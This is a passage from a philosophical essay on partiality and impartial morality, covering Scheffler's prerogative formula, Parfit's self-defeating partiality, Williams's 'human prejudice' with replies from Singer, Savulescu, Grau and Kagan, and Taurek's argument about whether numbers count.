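The appeal to integrity also does not show that the woman has a right to the water. George is deciding what to do with his own working life, and nobody proposes to force him to work in the laboratory. But projects also need land, money and water, and a person's devotion to a project does not make these things hers. One of the five may have spent thirty years on an orchard that is now dying. If integrity entitled the woman to the water, it would seem to entitle him to it too. People can also organise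 their lives around very bad projects. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, mentions the con artist, the sadist who tortures political prisoners for a living and the mercenary who loves violence. Such people may or may not have integrity, but morality does not need to accommodate what they want to do.

### A limited extra weight

Scheffler nevertheless thinks Williams identified a real problem, which is that consequentialism makes each person responsible without limit for producing the best outcome. One crude way to limit that responsibility would be to let people do as they like half the time and require them to do what is best the other half. He rejects this because it splits each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and puts no moral restraint on the egoist. He prefers to let people give their own interests extra weight in all their decisions.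 An agent may then choose an outcome that is worse overall, provided it is not too much worse compared with the sacrifice the better one would require of her.

Let *B* be the total benefit to others if the agent gives something up, and *S* her sacrifice in doing so. If she keeps it, the net impartial loss is *B* − *S*. Her prerogative covers keeping it if

(*B* − *S*) / *S* ≤ *M*,

where *M* is a fixed number. In the water case *B* is 10 and *S* is 6, so the left-hand side is (10 − 6)/6, or about 0.67, and she may keep the water if *M* is at least that large. If twenty people would each gain 2 units, it becomes (40 − 6)/6, or about 5.67.

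Adding 1 to both sides turns the condition into *B*/*S* ≤ 1 + *M*. So an *M* of 0.67 is the same thing as counting her own interests at about 1.67 times their impartial weight, and with twenty recipients she would have to count them at about 6.67 times. Shelly Kagan, a critic of moral prerogatives, prefers this second form. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), calls the original wording "rather garbled", since read literally it compares a difference between two amounts with a proportion. Scheffler used the second form himself in a later essay. (Both of them write *M* for the whole weight, so their *M* is larger by 1 than the one used here.)

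The agent's choice has to pass this test against every better option she has, so the prerogative permits less than it first seems to. Suppose the woman's *M* is 1, and that she could also run a small pipe to the five, in which case she would lose 1 unit and they would gain 4 in total. She may keep all the water rather than release all of it, because 0.67 is less than 1. But she may not keep it all rather than run the pipe, because (4 − 1)/1 is 3, which is more than 1. She may stop at the pipe, because if she released everything she would lose 5 more units and the others would gain 6 more, and (6 − 5)/5 is only 0.2.

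Scheffler calls this kind of theory a "hybrid" because it adds a prerogative to consequentialism but no restrictions, so the agent may always do what is best overall. He also suggests that people ordinarily forfeit the prerogative when they voluntarily take on obligations. If the woman had promised her water to the five, she could break the promise to bring about a better outcome, but not simply because the water is worth 6 units to her.

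### What could determine the size of the weight

If *M* is zero the prerogative disappears, and if it has no upper limit the prerogative turns into egoism. Scheffler leaves the number open. He also leaves open whether morality can ever require certain very large sacrifices, whatever is at stake for others. (John Taurek's example of a man who needs his own drug to survive is a well-known case of this sort.)

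People's judgments about cases suggest rough limits on this weight. In the earlier figures for Singer's pond, the man loses 1 unit if he muddies his clothes and the child loses 1,000 if she drowns. He must wade in only if his total weight, 1 + *M*, is below 1,000. Kagan observes that most of us think we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If losing that much would set someone back 20 units, a permission to keep it implies a weight of at least 50. But a weight of 50 would let the woman keep her water from 150 people who would each gain 2 units from it, which seems to me too permissive.

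Perhaps no single weight fits every case. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) criticises Scheffler's account and sketches a prerogative in which values, costs and reasons are not in fixed proportion. For example, the weight could grow with the sacrifice, so that a person may count a loss of 20 units at fifty times its size but a loss of 6 at only three or four times. This would fit the judgments better, but we would also have to explain why the weight grows.

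It would be better to derive the weight from the reason for having a prerogative. Scheffler's reason is that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal importance, and that a moral theory can reflect this by not always requiring them to do what is best. Kagan accepts that people care in this way but asks why permission is a sensible response. A consequentialist also responds to it, by counting the loss as especially large when someone has to abandon a project she cares about. And since even a generous prerogative allows people less concern for themselves than they feel, Scheffler's argument seems either to support egoism or to leave the weight unspecified.

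Kagan suggests two ways to repair it, without being sure that either works:

- Morality cannot require what people lack the motivation to do, as Griffin also argues. *M* would then depend on where the limits of motivation lie.
- Commitments and close relationships are valuable, and they could not survive if people always had to do what was best. *M* would then have to be large enough for them to survive.

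The appeal to commitments looks more promising to me, although it would support the woman's claim to her marsh better than her claim to her baths. An impartialist could also ask how much weight everyone would accept each agent giving its own interests, knowing that each of them will sometimes hold the well and sometimes be thirsty. This might well produce an answer, but the permission would again depend on an impartial justification, which partialists hoped to avoid.

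It is also hard to explain how the woman can be free to do either. If her reasons to keep the water outweigh her reasons to release it, releasing it goes against the balance of reasons, yet most people would call it generous. David Heyd proposed in *Supererogation* (1982) that reasons of personal autonomy and reasons to promote the general welfare cannot be compared in strength. That would leave her free to choose, but as Kagan points out, it would leave her just as free to refuse when she could save a life with almost no sacrifice.

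The solution is probably that a consideration can justify an act without requiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes "requiring" from "permissive" factors that might supplement the duty to promote the good. If the woman's interest in her own life is a permissive factor, it can justify her keeping the water without counting against her if she gives it away. Lange describes a different proposal that also explains her freedom to do either. Under it, she may act on the impartial ranking of her options or on the ranking from her own perspective. But if her own ranking gives other people no weight, the proposal would permit her to keep a bucket of water while a town died of thirst, so it must also specify how much weight her ranking gives them.

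### Whether a permission to keep is also a permission to take

The prerogative depends only on how much each party loses, not on how the loss comes about. Kagan objected that if I may let a stranger die rather than pay $10,000, then it seems I may also kill my rich uncle to inherit $10,000. In each case the choice is between $10,000 for me and somebody's life. If *M* is low enough that I may not kill my uncle, it is also low enough that I must pay to save the stranger.

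Suppose instead that the five hold the water supply and get 2 units each from it, and the woman could divert it for a gain of 6. The others would lose 10, and (10 − 6)/6 is about 0.67, as before. So if *M* is large enough to permit her to keep her own water, it is also large enough to permit her to take theirs. Raising *M* to make morality less demanding makes the problem worse, since an *M* of 4 would permit her to take water from fifteen people.

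Scheffler's main reply is that the agent rarely has the same amount at stake in the two acts. I lose nothing by not posting poisoned food to people in a distant country, whereas preventing starvation there would be expensive. The two sums of $10,000 are not equivalent either. People usually mind losing what they have more than going without something they never had, and someone who kills for an inheritance is likely to feel horror and shame and to risk prison. Similarly, if guilt and her neighbours' anger would reduce the woman's gain from taking the water by 4 units, she would gain only 2. The ratio is then (10 − 2)/2, or 4, and an *M* of 1 would allow her to keep her own supply but not to take anyone else's.

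This works for people with a normal conscience. A thief who feels no guilt and expects to get away with it loses less by stealing, so the prerogative would allow him more than it allows decent people. Scheffler raises this objection himself and answers that some of the penalties are not psychological, and that a lack of qualms does not show that a crime is really in the criminal's interest. Both points are true, but I doubt they cover every case. Some thefts do benefit the thief, and it would be strange if theft were wrong only when it did not.

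He also argues that a world in which people routinely harmed one another for gain would be far worse than one in which they only declined to make large gifts to strangers. This is surely right, but the prerogative applies to acts one at a time, and a single theft does not bring about such a world. Scheffler therefore considers applying the test to rules as well as to acts, and admits that the details would be controversial.

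Scheffler's most direct answer is to change the prerogative. On a "no-harm" version, people may favour themselves, but not by harming others to bring about an outcome that is less than the best. He thinks the same limit can cover theft and lying. Critics may say that any good reason for this limit would also be a reason against harming people for the greater good. Scheffler once gave up the no-harm version because he found that objection decisive. He later changed his mind, partly because a general practice of harming people for private gain would have terrible effects. Those effects could justify banning the practice without giving any reason to ban harms that do more good than any alternative.

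Even if he is right about this, a hybrid theory does not protect the woman from having the water taken from her. The no-harm version forbids her to take it from the five, since that lowers the total by 4 units. But if she has the water and they take it from her, the total rises by 4. She would do nothing wrong by holding on to it, but unless the taking has bad effects elsewhere, the theory also permits them to pull it out of her hands, because it is never wrong on such a theory to do what is best overall.

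So a permission to keep the water needs a separate restriction on taking it. Common-sense morality includes both, but the restriction is harder to defend. Scheffler finds it puzzling that an act could be wrong when it would prevent several more acts of exactly the same kind and have no other relevant effects. Anyone defending the woman has to answer him and explain why the water counts as hers.

### When everyone looks after their own

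Parfit's objection to partiality, also from *Reasons and Persons*, is that people who give priority to those close to them can fail by the standards of their own partial aims, so it does not rely on an impartial standpoint. Suppose Ann and Beth each have one child and cannot communicate. Each can give her own child a benefit of 2 or the other's child a benefit of 3.

| | Beth helps her own child | Beth helps Ann's child |
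|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps her own child** | Ann's child 2, Beth's child 2 | Ann's child 5, Beth's child 0 |
| **Ann helps Beth's child** | Ann's child 0, Beth's child 5 | Ann's child 3, Beth's child 3 |

Whatever Beth does, Ann's child gets 2 more units if Ann helps her own child rather than Beth's, and the same is true for Beth. But if both parents help their own child, each child gets 2, when each would have had 3 if both had helped the other's child. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be worse achieved than if nobody had. A morality that tells parents to put their own children first is self-defeating in this sense.

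Rational egoism is also collectively self-defeating, since Ann and Beth could be choosing benefits for themselves. Parfit does not think this refutes egoism, which is a theory about what it is rational for an individual to do, not a code for a group. He argues that morality is different because we expect everyone to be able to follow it together, so a morality that makes things worse for all of us by its own standards needs revising.

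The water case would have this structure if all six people held a supply worth 6 units to its holder or 2 to each of the others. In the original case, the five have nothing to give the woman in return. If everybody keeps their supply, each person has 6 units. If everybody releases it, each person receives 2 units from each of the five others, for a total of 10. Yet whatever the others do, each person is better off keeping their own supply.

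Partialists can say that Ann and Beth should make an agreement. A parent who cares about her child has strong reason to promise to help the other child in exchange for the same promise, and a duty to keep promises is agent-relative. This seems to me a complete answer for two parents who can talk to each other. It helps less with the millions of people who might overfish a sea to feed their families, since they cannot all exchange promises. They can support laws that bind everyone, but someone has to work to get those laws passed, and each family does best if others do that work.

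Another reply is that parents want more than for their children to do well. Ann may also want to look after her child herself, and she achieves that aim even when both children end up with 2. This is plausible for reading bedtime stories but much less so for vaccines, where a parent who insisted on giving the smaller benefit herself would seem to care more about her own role than about her child.

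Defenders of prerogatives can add that the argument applies mainly to *duties* of partiality. A prerogative allows Ann to help her own child but does not require her to, so she and Beth can both do the better thing without violating it. That is correct, but a morality that merely permits everyone to end up worse off gives them little help in avoiding that outcome.

Parfit's proposed revision is also more limited than an impartialist might hope. Roughly, it asks people to stop giving priority to their own loved ones when enough others will do the same to make everyone's loved ones better off. Ann should help Beth's child if Beth will help hers. If Beth will not, the revision gives Ann no reason to leave her own child with nothing, even though giving Beth's child 3 units would be impartially better than giving her own 2.

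## The case for loyalty to one's own kind

The agents so far have been individuals looking after themselves or their children, but a group can also hold something that would benefit outsiders more. Suppose a town has a water supply worth 6 units in total to its residents. Settlers from another planet, as intelligent and self-aware as the townspeople, live across the valley and would gain 10 units from it. One resident, Ruth, has her own well and no friends or relatives among the people who use the supply. She votes to keep the water in the town because those people are human and the settlers are not. Since she isn't acting from self-interest or family feeling, her vote makes sense only if shared humanity is a reason to favour somebody.

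### Whether partiality extends to strangers

Lange describes three main accounts of what justifies partiality: a person's projects, her relationships, or the value of the individuals she cares about. Defenders of these accounts mostly have friends and family in mind, and none of the three easily justifies partiality toward a stranger of the same species.

The project view appeals to the ground projects that Williams thought give a life its meaning. A doctor who has spent her career fighting malaria has made human health her project, so on this view she has a reason to favour humans. But belonging to a species takes no effort, and most people have never made a project of it. Duties are also hard to explain on this view, because people can usually give up a project without wronging anyone. Defenders reply that *joint* projects can create duties. Perhaps human science or civilisation is a joint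 project, but then a settler who works in the town's laboratory takes part in it and a human hermit does not.

On the relationship view, relationships are valuable in themselves and give the people in them reasons to favour each other. Critics object that a man who visits a sick friend is thinking about the friend, not the friendship. Defenders answer that he can value the friendship while thinking about the friend. Ruth faces a more basic difficulty because she has never met most of the people she is voting for.

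According to the individuals view, we are partial to a person in response to her own value. The relationship is only a background condition that explains why her value gives a special reason to one agent and not another. A defender of Ruth could say that common humanity is such a condition. But the settlers are valuable individuals too, and the defender would still have to explain why sharing a species gives someone a special reason when sharing a blood group does not.

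In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) try to explain loyalty to one's own kind. They imagine a man on a pier who can save either two drowning strangers or one other drowning person. He may save the one instead of the two strangers if the one is his brother, but not merely because they share a race or sex. Partiality towards a group therefore needs an attachment that is valuable in itself. They look for one in the shared history over which humans developed, only with other humans, the capacities that set them apart from other animals.

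The resulting reason may be weak. In one of their cases, a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person are in different rooms of a burning building, and a rescuer has time to save only one. They think the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial, but they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human if the human is also a person. They suggest that what we owe to persons as such might have "lexical priority" over partiality to humanity, which means that no amount of partiality could outweigh it. Partiality would then do little more than break ties. If what Ruth owes to persons includes helping them where the help does most good, 10 against 6 is not a tie and she should vote the other way.

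Pugh and colleagues present this only as a sketch, and note that Cottingham and Scheffler, whose work they draw on, doubt that partiality for humanity makes sense. It is also not obvious why, if shared history can justify favouring a stranger, only the history of the whole species should count. Nations have shared histories too, and so do races, particularly where people have suffered together because of their race.

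### Williams on the human prejudice

Williams thought that "it's a human being" could be a reason without further justification. He argued for this in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from late in his life, which begins with the idea that humans have some definite importance in the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity believed this, and so did Luther, who thought humans were wretched but that their wretchedness was a central concern to God. Williams found a version of the same belief in Bertrand Russell's laments about how tiny and brief human life is. He thought Russell had confused failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans have neither a low nor a high rank in the universe.

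People who favour humans may believe only that humans matter more *to us*, not that humans matter more than anything else in absolute terms. Williams found it unsurprising that humans matter more to us, since everyone discussing the question is human.

Critics reply that favoring humans still needs a reason, because "he's one of us" is also what a racist thinks. Williams answered that racists have rarely treated race as a reason in itself. They either discriminated without explaining themselves or, once they had to justify it, made false claims about their victims' intelligence or character. But people do treat being human as a reason in itself. When they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking how intelligent the victims are. They also profess this concern openly, for instance when they speak of human rights.

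Williams then asked the critics why self-awareness and rationality should matter morally if being human does not. They might answer that we value these properties, but we value being human too. Or they might answer that a world containing rational, self-aware beings is simply better, which Williams regarded as another appeal to cosmic importance. He pointed out that insects could be said to have as good a claim to cosmic importance as we do, because they have evolved into an astonishing variety of forms.

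A utilitarian can avoid this choice by saying that suffering is what matters. Williams replied by attacking the "ideal observer", an imaginary figure who is aware of all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. He thought that taking on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone really guided by it would destroy the planet if he could. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both objected that an observer who also took account of happiness would not want to do this. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by suggesting that a being in such torment would find little consolation in the world's pleasures. He compares this to the question in *The Brothers Karamazov* of whether one would create a happy world if doing so required torturing a single child to death.

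Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument in this exchange. A hospital manager who felt every patient's pain would be unable to work, but she can count the patients and send more nurses to the fullest ward without feeling their pain. Impartialists can also make their case without the observer, as Nagel did in his argument about the burn patient.

Savulescu similarly argues that the badness of somebody's pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we care. Williams denied that such reasons exist. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her, including her loyalties. Grau points out that Savulescu would not win the argument even if he were right, because we might also have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't depend on what we already care about. But Williams's theory doesn't settle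 the matter in his favour either, because some people's motives could lead them, on reflection, to care about the settlers just as much as the townspeople.

### Visitors who would manage things better

Towards the end of the lecture, Williams imagines intelligent visitors arriving on Earth. He thinks that if they want to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. In the harder case, the visitors are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities.

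Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He argues that we already use this ethical concept whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human. We don't need to spell it out, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

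Williams does not think the resisters must be right. If humans and visitors can't live together, they might agree to keep their distance and not attack each other. If they are to live together under principles both accept, and those principles favour the visitors' programme, he says the collaborators must be right. But the visitors might then conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams doubts that a collaborator who objected to this could be sure the objection was not itself a prejudice. The only question left then, he writes, seems to be "Which side are you on?"

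Singer answers, in a passage Grau quotes, that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater misery. If that were the only way, he thinks we should reject the instinct to stand by our species as we would any other tribal instinct. Savulescu is more hesitant, saying that self-interest can make it rational for people to resist even when morality requires them to give up their lives. Grau objects that this does not answer Williams's question, which was whether someone with a universal *morality* could justify resisting.

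That is a fair criticism of Savulescu, but the story supports loyalty less than it seems to. Most people who resisted would be protecting their own lives and their children's, and a prerogative could permit that without any reference to species. A restriction on killing would also rule out the visitors' plan, whoever the victims were. Even if the visitors only removed our peculiarities painlessly, we could object that nobody asked us, as any self-aware being could. To see what loyalty adds, we need a case where these other considerations do not apply. Ruth's case comes closer than that of Williams's resisters, because she has nothing to lose and nobody is threatening to kill or alter anyone.

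### The comparison with racism

Savulescu does not accept that the human prejudice differs in structure from racism. A racist could stop inventing theories about intelligence and say that race matters to him and he needs no further reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they must work, and that Williams himself admitted the difference does not prove the human prejudice innocent. Both points are correct, but neither answers Savulescu's charge, because a racist who gives up his false theories becomes more honest without treating other people any better.

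Elsewhere in the lecture, Williams draws a stronger contrast between racism and our attitude to animals. He says that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since they cannot ask for justifications or judge ours. A white man who thought that the only question about black people was how "we" should treat "them" would already be prejudiced, because black people can do both. The difference is real, but it doesn't help Ruth, because the settlers can do both too. Williams himself says that anyone who saw the arrival of such visitors only as a question of how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

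He also notes that many people disapprove of group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Whether they see Ruth's vote as solidarity or bigotry may therefore depend on which side of the valley is stronger. If the settlers could easily take over the town, many people would admire Ruth for standing by her neighbours, but would condemn the same vote against a few thirsty refugees.

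### Whether species membership is arbitrary

Savulescu's other main objection is that being human amounts to having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain creatures, and that neither could matter morally. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon. We would probably not be very bothered, so he concludes that we do not really care about species.

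Grau answers that the concept we care about is the everyday one, which is much older than genetics. By that concept the silicon people *are* human, which is why the discovery would not bother us. He also uses an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who defends the moral importance of being human although she thinks we undervalue animals. We do not eat our dead, and a concern for rationality or self-awareness cannot explain this, because a corpse has no mental capacities. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a similar case: we think a child, but not even the cleverest chimpanzee, has a right to learn a language.

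McMahan concedes that such practices are hard to justify if we judge each being only by its own characteristics. He asks whether this is a reason to doubt that approach or the practices. Diamond's example at least shows that people care about something besides mental capacities. It is less clear how much that concern can justify, since a community could refuse to eat its dead and still share its water equally with the settlers.

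In Grau's reply, silicon people are human because they have lived among us as neighbours and colleagues. But then a settler whose family had lived in the town for three generations would seem to have a good claim to be human as well. The loyalty would be based on a shared way of life, which outsiders can join, and no longer on species in any ordinary sense. This makes it easier to defend, but less useful to anyone who wants a permanent line between humans and everybody else.

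### Kagan on personhood

Shelly Kagan, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), thinks that Singer is too quick to call the preference for humans a prejudice. Someone may judge on reflection that human interests count for more, and Singer's own principles also depend on judgments of this kind. But Kagan doubts that many people hold this view. Superman comes from Krypton and isn't human, yet hardly anyone would say that his interests count for less than ours. Kagan suggests that people actually favour persons, by which he means, roughly, beings that are rational and self-aware.

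Some human beings are so severely impaired that they are not persons in this sense, yet most people think they matter more than animals with similar capacities. Kagan proposes that it can matter that a being *could have been* a person. A man who suffered brain damage as a baby would be a person now without the injury, which is not true of a dog. Kagan calls such a being a "modal person" and tentatively gives it a higher standing than an animal, but possibly a lower one than an actual person.

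The proposal depends on which possibilities count. It is easy to say that the injured man could have been a person. It is harder to say this of someone impaired by genes he had from conception, because a child with very different genes might have been somebody else. And if a surgeon could one day rebuild a dog's brain, perhaps the dog could have been a person too. In *Humanism* (2018), Kieran Setiya takes a simpler position, closer to Williams's. He holds that we have reason to care about human beings as such, whatever their capacities, and that this respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities. His position also avoids giving them a lower rank, which many people would find the least acceptable part of Kagan's view.

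Superman is a good counterexample to the claim that humans have a higher moral status than any other being. But he is not a counterexample to loyalty. Ruth could agree that the settlers are persons whose interests matter exactly as much as anyone's, and say that she has an additional reason to help humans because she is one. Her position is agent-relative, and Kagan's example leaves it untouched. (Savulescu goes further than Kagan and lets moral status rise with mental capacity, so that cleverer beings have a stronger right to live.)

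### What loyalty can excuse

McMahan was Williams's doctoral student and found the lecture deeply disappointing. In *Bernard Williams: A Reminiscence*, he argues that even if belonging to the same species is a significant relationship, it can justify much less than Williams needed. Relationships strengthen our reasons to benefit people. A father has far more reason to help his own child than to help a stranger, but it would be absurd for him to think he has much less reason not to kill the stranger than not to kill his child. In the same way, we may have more reason to help a severely impaired human than to help an animal with similar capacities, but our reason not to torment or kill him would not be much weaker if he were not human.

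This asymmetry may not be perfect. Lange notes that a parent might be permitted to harm somebody to get her child a badly needed benefit, when she could not do the same for a stranger. A mother could perhaps push past a man and bruise him to reach her daughter's medicine. But this permission comes from one of the closest relationships there is. Williams never said how strong a relationship species membership is, and McMahan's other objection is that it is one of the most distant, alongside membership of the same race.

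A defender of Williams could dispute that placement by arguing that people's lives depend on their common humanity in ways that they do not depend on race. Even so, the objection about harm is very strong. If the settlers held the water and the town could gain 6 units by seizing it, Ruth's loyalty would give her a reason to wish that the town had it, but it would not give the town permission to take it. Loyalty explains much better why she might share water from her own well with thirsty townspeople before offering any to the settlers.

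### If the visitors are loyal too

Williams's principle, in the form Nagel used for agent-relative reasons, would be that every agent *p* has an extra reason to do an act if it will benefit a member of *p*'s kind. A settler then has the same extra reason to favour settlers that a human has to favour humans. Humans could reject this symmetry only by claiming that their loyalty is better because humans are more important, and Williams denied that we need to make that claim.

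Suppose a new spring appears in the valley. Nobody has a claim to it, only one community can use it, and it is worth 6 units to the town and 10 to the settlers. If humans count human interests double, they get 12 against 10 and favour the town. If settlers count settlers' interests double, they get 20 against 6 and favour themselves. Neither side has made a mistake, because the principle gives each a different aim, but it does not determine who should have the spring.

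An official with authority over both communities can't use it to decide either. Her role requires her to be impartial between them, and since nobody has a prior claim, she should favour the settlers, who would benefit more.

Loyalty can justify more when the town already has the water. If Ruth may count human interests at five-thirds of their impartial weight or more, she may vote to keep the 6 units in the town. But this is a high figure for a relationship with strangers, especially if the partiality is as weak as Pugh and colleagues think. Ruth's permission to vote this way also doesn't oblige the settlers to accept the result. Even on an impartial count, they would gain more from the water than the town would, and their loyalty to each other gives them a further reason to want it.

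If loyalty were the only consideration on each side, both could be justified in fighting for the water. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. Stirner was defending himself, not a right, so he had no complaint against the tiger. In the valley, the stronger community would get the water, and the losers, as under egoism, would have no grounds for complaint.

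Unlike tigers, the settlers can make agreements. Each community may do better for its own members by promising not to raid the other, just as Ann and Beth could each do better for her own child by making a deal. Loyalty can therefore be a reason to make peace, but only while each side has something to fear or gain from the other, and a much stronger community might have neither. If the settlers could take the town's water at no risk to themselves, the town would have a complaint against them only under a restriction that protects all self-aware beings from robbery, whatever their species. That restriction would also protect the settlers' wells from Ruth's neighbours.

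## Whether the larger group has the stronger claim

The case for releasing the water depends on adding up the five gains of 2 units each, which total 10, more than the 6 the woman would lose. But no single person receives the 10 units. Each of the five gains less than the woman would lose, so someone who refuses to add up different people's gains can deny that the five have the stronger claim.

### David and the five strangers

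In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) refuses to add up different people's losses, even when lives are at stake. He imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek thinks he may save David, though most people think he should save the five unless there is a special reason not to. If he cared equally about all six, he would toss a coin, and he would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

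He first supposes that the drug is David's own. Someone might tell David that his death would be a bad thing but that five deaths would be far worse. David could reply, "Worse for whom?" His death would be worse for him, and each stranger's death would be worse for that stranger. David would not expect any of them to die for his sake, and he wrongs none of them by using what is his. Taurek then extends the permission to other people:

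1. David may use his drug to save himself and not the five.
2. If David may do this, then so may anyone else who owns the drug and has no special obligations to the five.
3. So an owner who is not in danger does not have to save the five either.

Most people think a man may keep his own arm even if he could save a stranger's life by losing it. Taurek's second step then has a surprising implication, which he accepts: a bystander who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything herself, may save the arm.

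In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David's permission is agent-relative. It allows each person to give priority to *himself*, so it does not apply to a bystander who saves David. This seems to answer the argument completely, because anyone who believes in prerogatives can let David keep his drug and still hold that a bystander should save the five.

Taurek also argues that he could give his drug to David if he merely knew and liked him, and that liking someone is too weak a reason to override a real duty. An army doctor with five dying soldiers, for example, could not give their medicine to a foreign friend. Taurek infers that he never had a duty to save the five strangers. Parfit's answer depends on how close the friend is. If the rescuer would simply prefer to save David, perhaps she should save the five. If she loves him, his death would be a terrible loss to her, and people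 may have to bear losses to keep a contract that they need not bear to help strangers.

### Whether separate losses add up

Taurek's more fundamental objection is to adding different people's losses together. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, he would save five of them rather than the sixth, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about people because of what their losses mean to *them*. If five people died, each would lose his own life, and the other four deaths would not make that loss any greater for him. Similarly, many slight headaches in different people do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

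Parfit agrees that nobody feels the combined suffering of several people, but he thinks it is real. A person might decide that fifty minor headaches over the years would be worse than one migraine, because she would suffer more. If fifty people each have one such headache, they suffer about as much in total, in exactly the same sense. C. S. Lewis claimed that two people with toothache do not make twice as much pain, since no one feels double. Parfit asks why we should not also require the pain to be felt at a single moment. Even the worst agony would then amount to very little, because nobody minds a pain that is short enough.

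This shows that the sum makes sense, but not that it should guide a rescuer. The person with fifty headaches endures them all and can compare them with a migraine, while no one endures the headaches of fifty people. Still, Taurek's alternative is hard to accept, because it implies that a million people's suffering is no worse than one person's. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, makes this a little easier to believe by pointing out that, on Taurek's view, a rescuer who could save Bob and Cait must not save only Bob, because that would be worse for Cait and better for nobody. Taurek can therefore object to every needless death. But if one disaster would kill a million people and another would kill one different person, he cannot say that the first would be worse.

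### Breaking a tie

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon try to show that numbers matter without adding people's claims together. Suppose a rescuer can save either Al or Bob, and their claims balance. Then she learns that saving Bob would also save Cait. If she still treats the choice as a tie, she decides as she would if Cait were not there. Kamm argues that this fails to count Cait equally, and that Cait's claim must therefore break the tie. In Taurek's case, David's claim balances that of one stranger, and the other four strangers' claims are unopposed.

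Muñoz uses voting rules to argue that equality does not require this. Under majority rule, one extra vote breaks a tie. Under unanimity rule, everyone has a veto, so an extra vote changes nothing if anyone is still opposed. Both rules treat voters as equals, since neither result would change if two voters swapped preferences. Taurek can say that he gives Al, Bob and Cait the same veto. Tyler Doggett, in *What is Wrong with Kamm's and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, likewise argues that saving the few is fair even by Kamm's and Scanlon's standards.

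Taurek's view is consistent with equality. But vetoes are an odd model for a rescue. In politics a veto leaves things as they are, but here everyone dies if the rescuer does nothing. She has to override somebody's veto, and it seems natural to override as few as possible.

Kamm's second argument is that saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, and saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al, so saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Al. Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the claim that saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al. Their deaths may be "on a par", meaning that neither is worse but they are bad in different ways, because they are losses to different people. Options on a par can stay that way when one improves. For example, a student torn between law and music may still be torn after the law firm offers her another £100.

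The comparison helps Taurek only if saving Cait's life, like the £100, is too small an improvement to settle the choice. Some improvements are large enough to settle a choice between options on a par. In Muñoz's example, saving one man's finger is on a par with saving another's, but saving a third man's life is better than either. The two sides already disagreed about whether saving a second life is a large enough improvement. Muñoz suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle the matter, although he finds Taurek's view close to incredible.

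### Choices that go round in a circle

Michael Otsuka argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. Cohen explains Otsuka's example in *Don't Count on Taurek*. Four people cannot move their arms or legs, and a rescuer has three pills. A, B and C would each regain the use of both arms with one pill and gain nothing from more. Susan, the fourth person, would regain the use of one arm with the first pill, the other arm with the second and a leg with the third.

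Suppose the rescuer plans to give A, B and C a pill each. If she moved C's pill to Susan, C would lose the use of two arms so that Susan could have the use of one. That looks wrong, and moving B's pill and then A's looks wrong for the same reason. But someone who ignores the number of people on each side must choose between the first plan and the last by comparing Susan with one other person at a time. Susan would recover three limbs and A only two, so they must conclude that Susan should get all three pills, even though each change that led to that plan made things worse.

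Kirsten Meyer replies that all four start out equally badly off and all could gain something serious, so nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. Cohen doubts this. If two equally well-off scientists are falling into volcanoes and one would suffer far more, a rescuer who can catch only one should save the one who would suffer more. He then revises Otsuka's example so that the pills relieve pain, and each of the four people will suffer pain of 10 without help.

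| Who gets the pills | A's pain | B's pain | C's pain | Fourth person's pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C get one each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| A, B and the fourth get one each | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| A gets one, the fourth gets two | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 22 |
| The fourth gets all three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Each row looks worse than the one above it, because somebody misses 9 units of relief and the fourth person gains only 5, 4 or 1. But if the rescuer compares the first and last rows one person at a time, the last row looks better, because the fourth person gains 10 in it and A gains only 9 in the first. Someone who thinks numbers count avoids this circle by preferring the first row. Cohen thinks that someone who holds a lottery with better odds for larger groups can avoid it too, and that only the view that numbers do not count at all leads to it.

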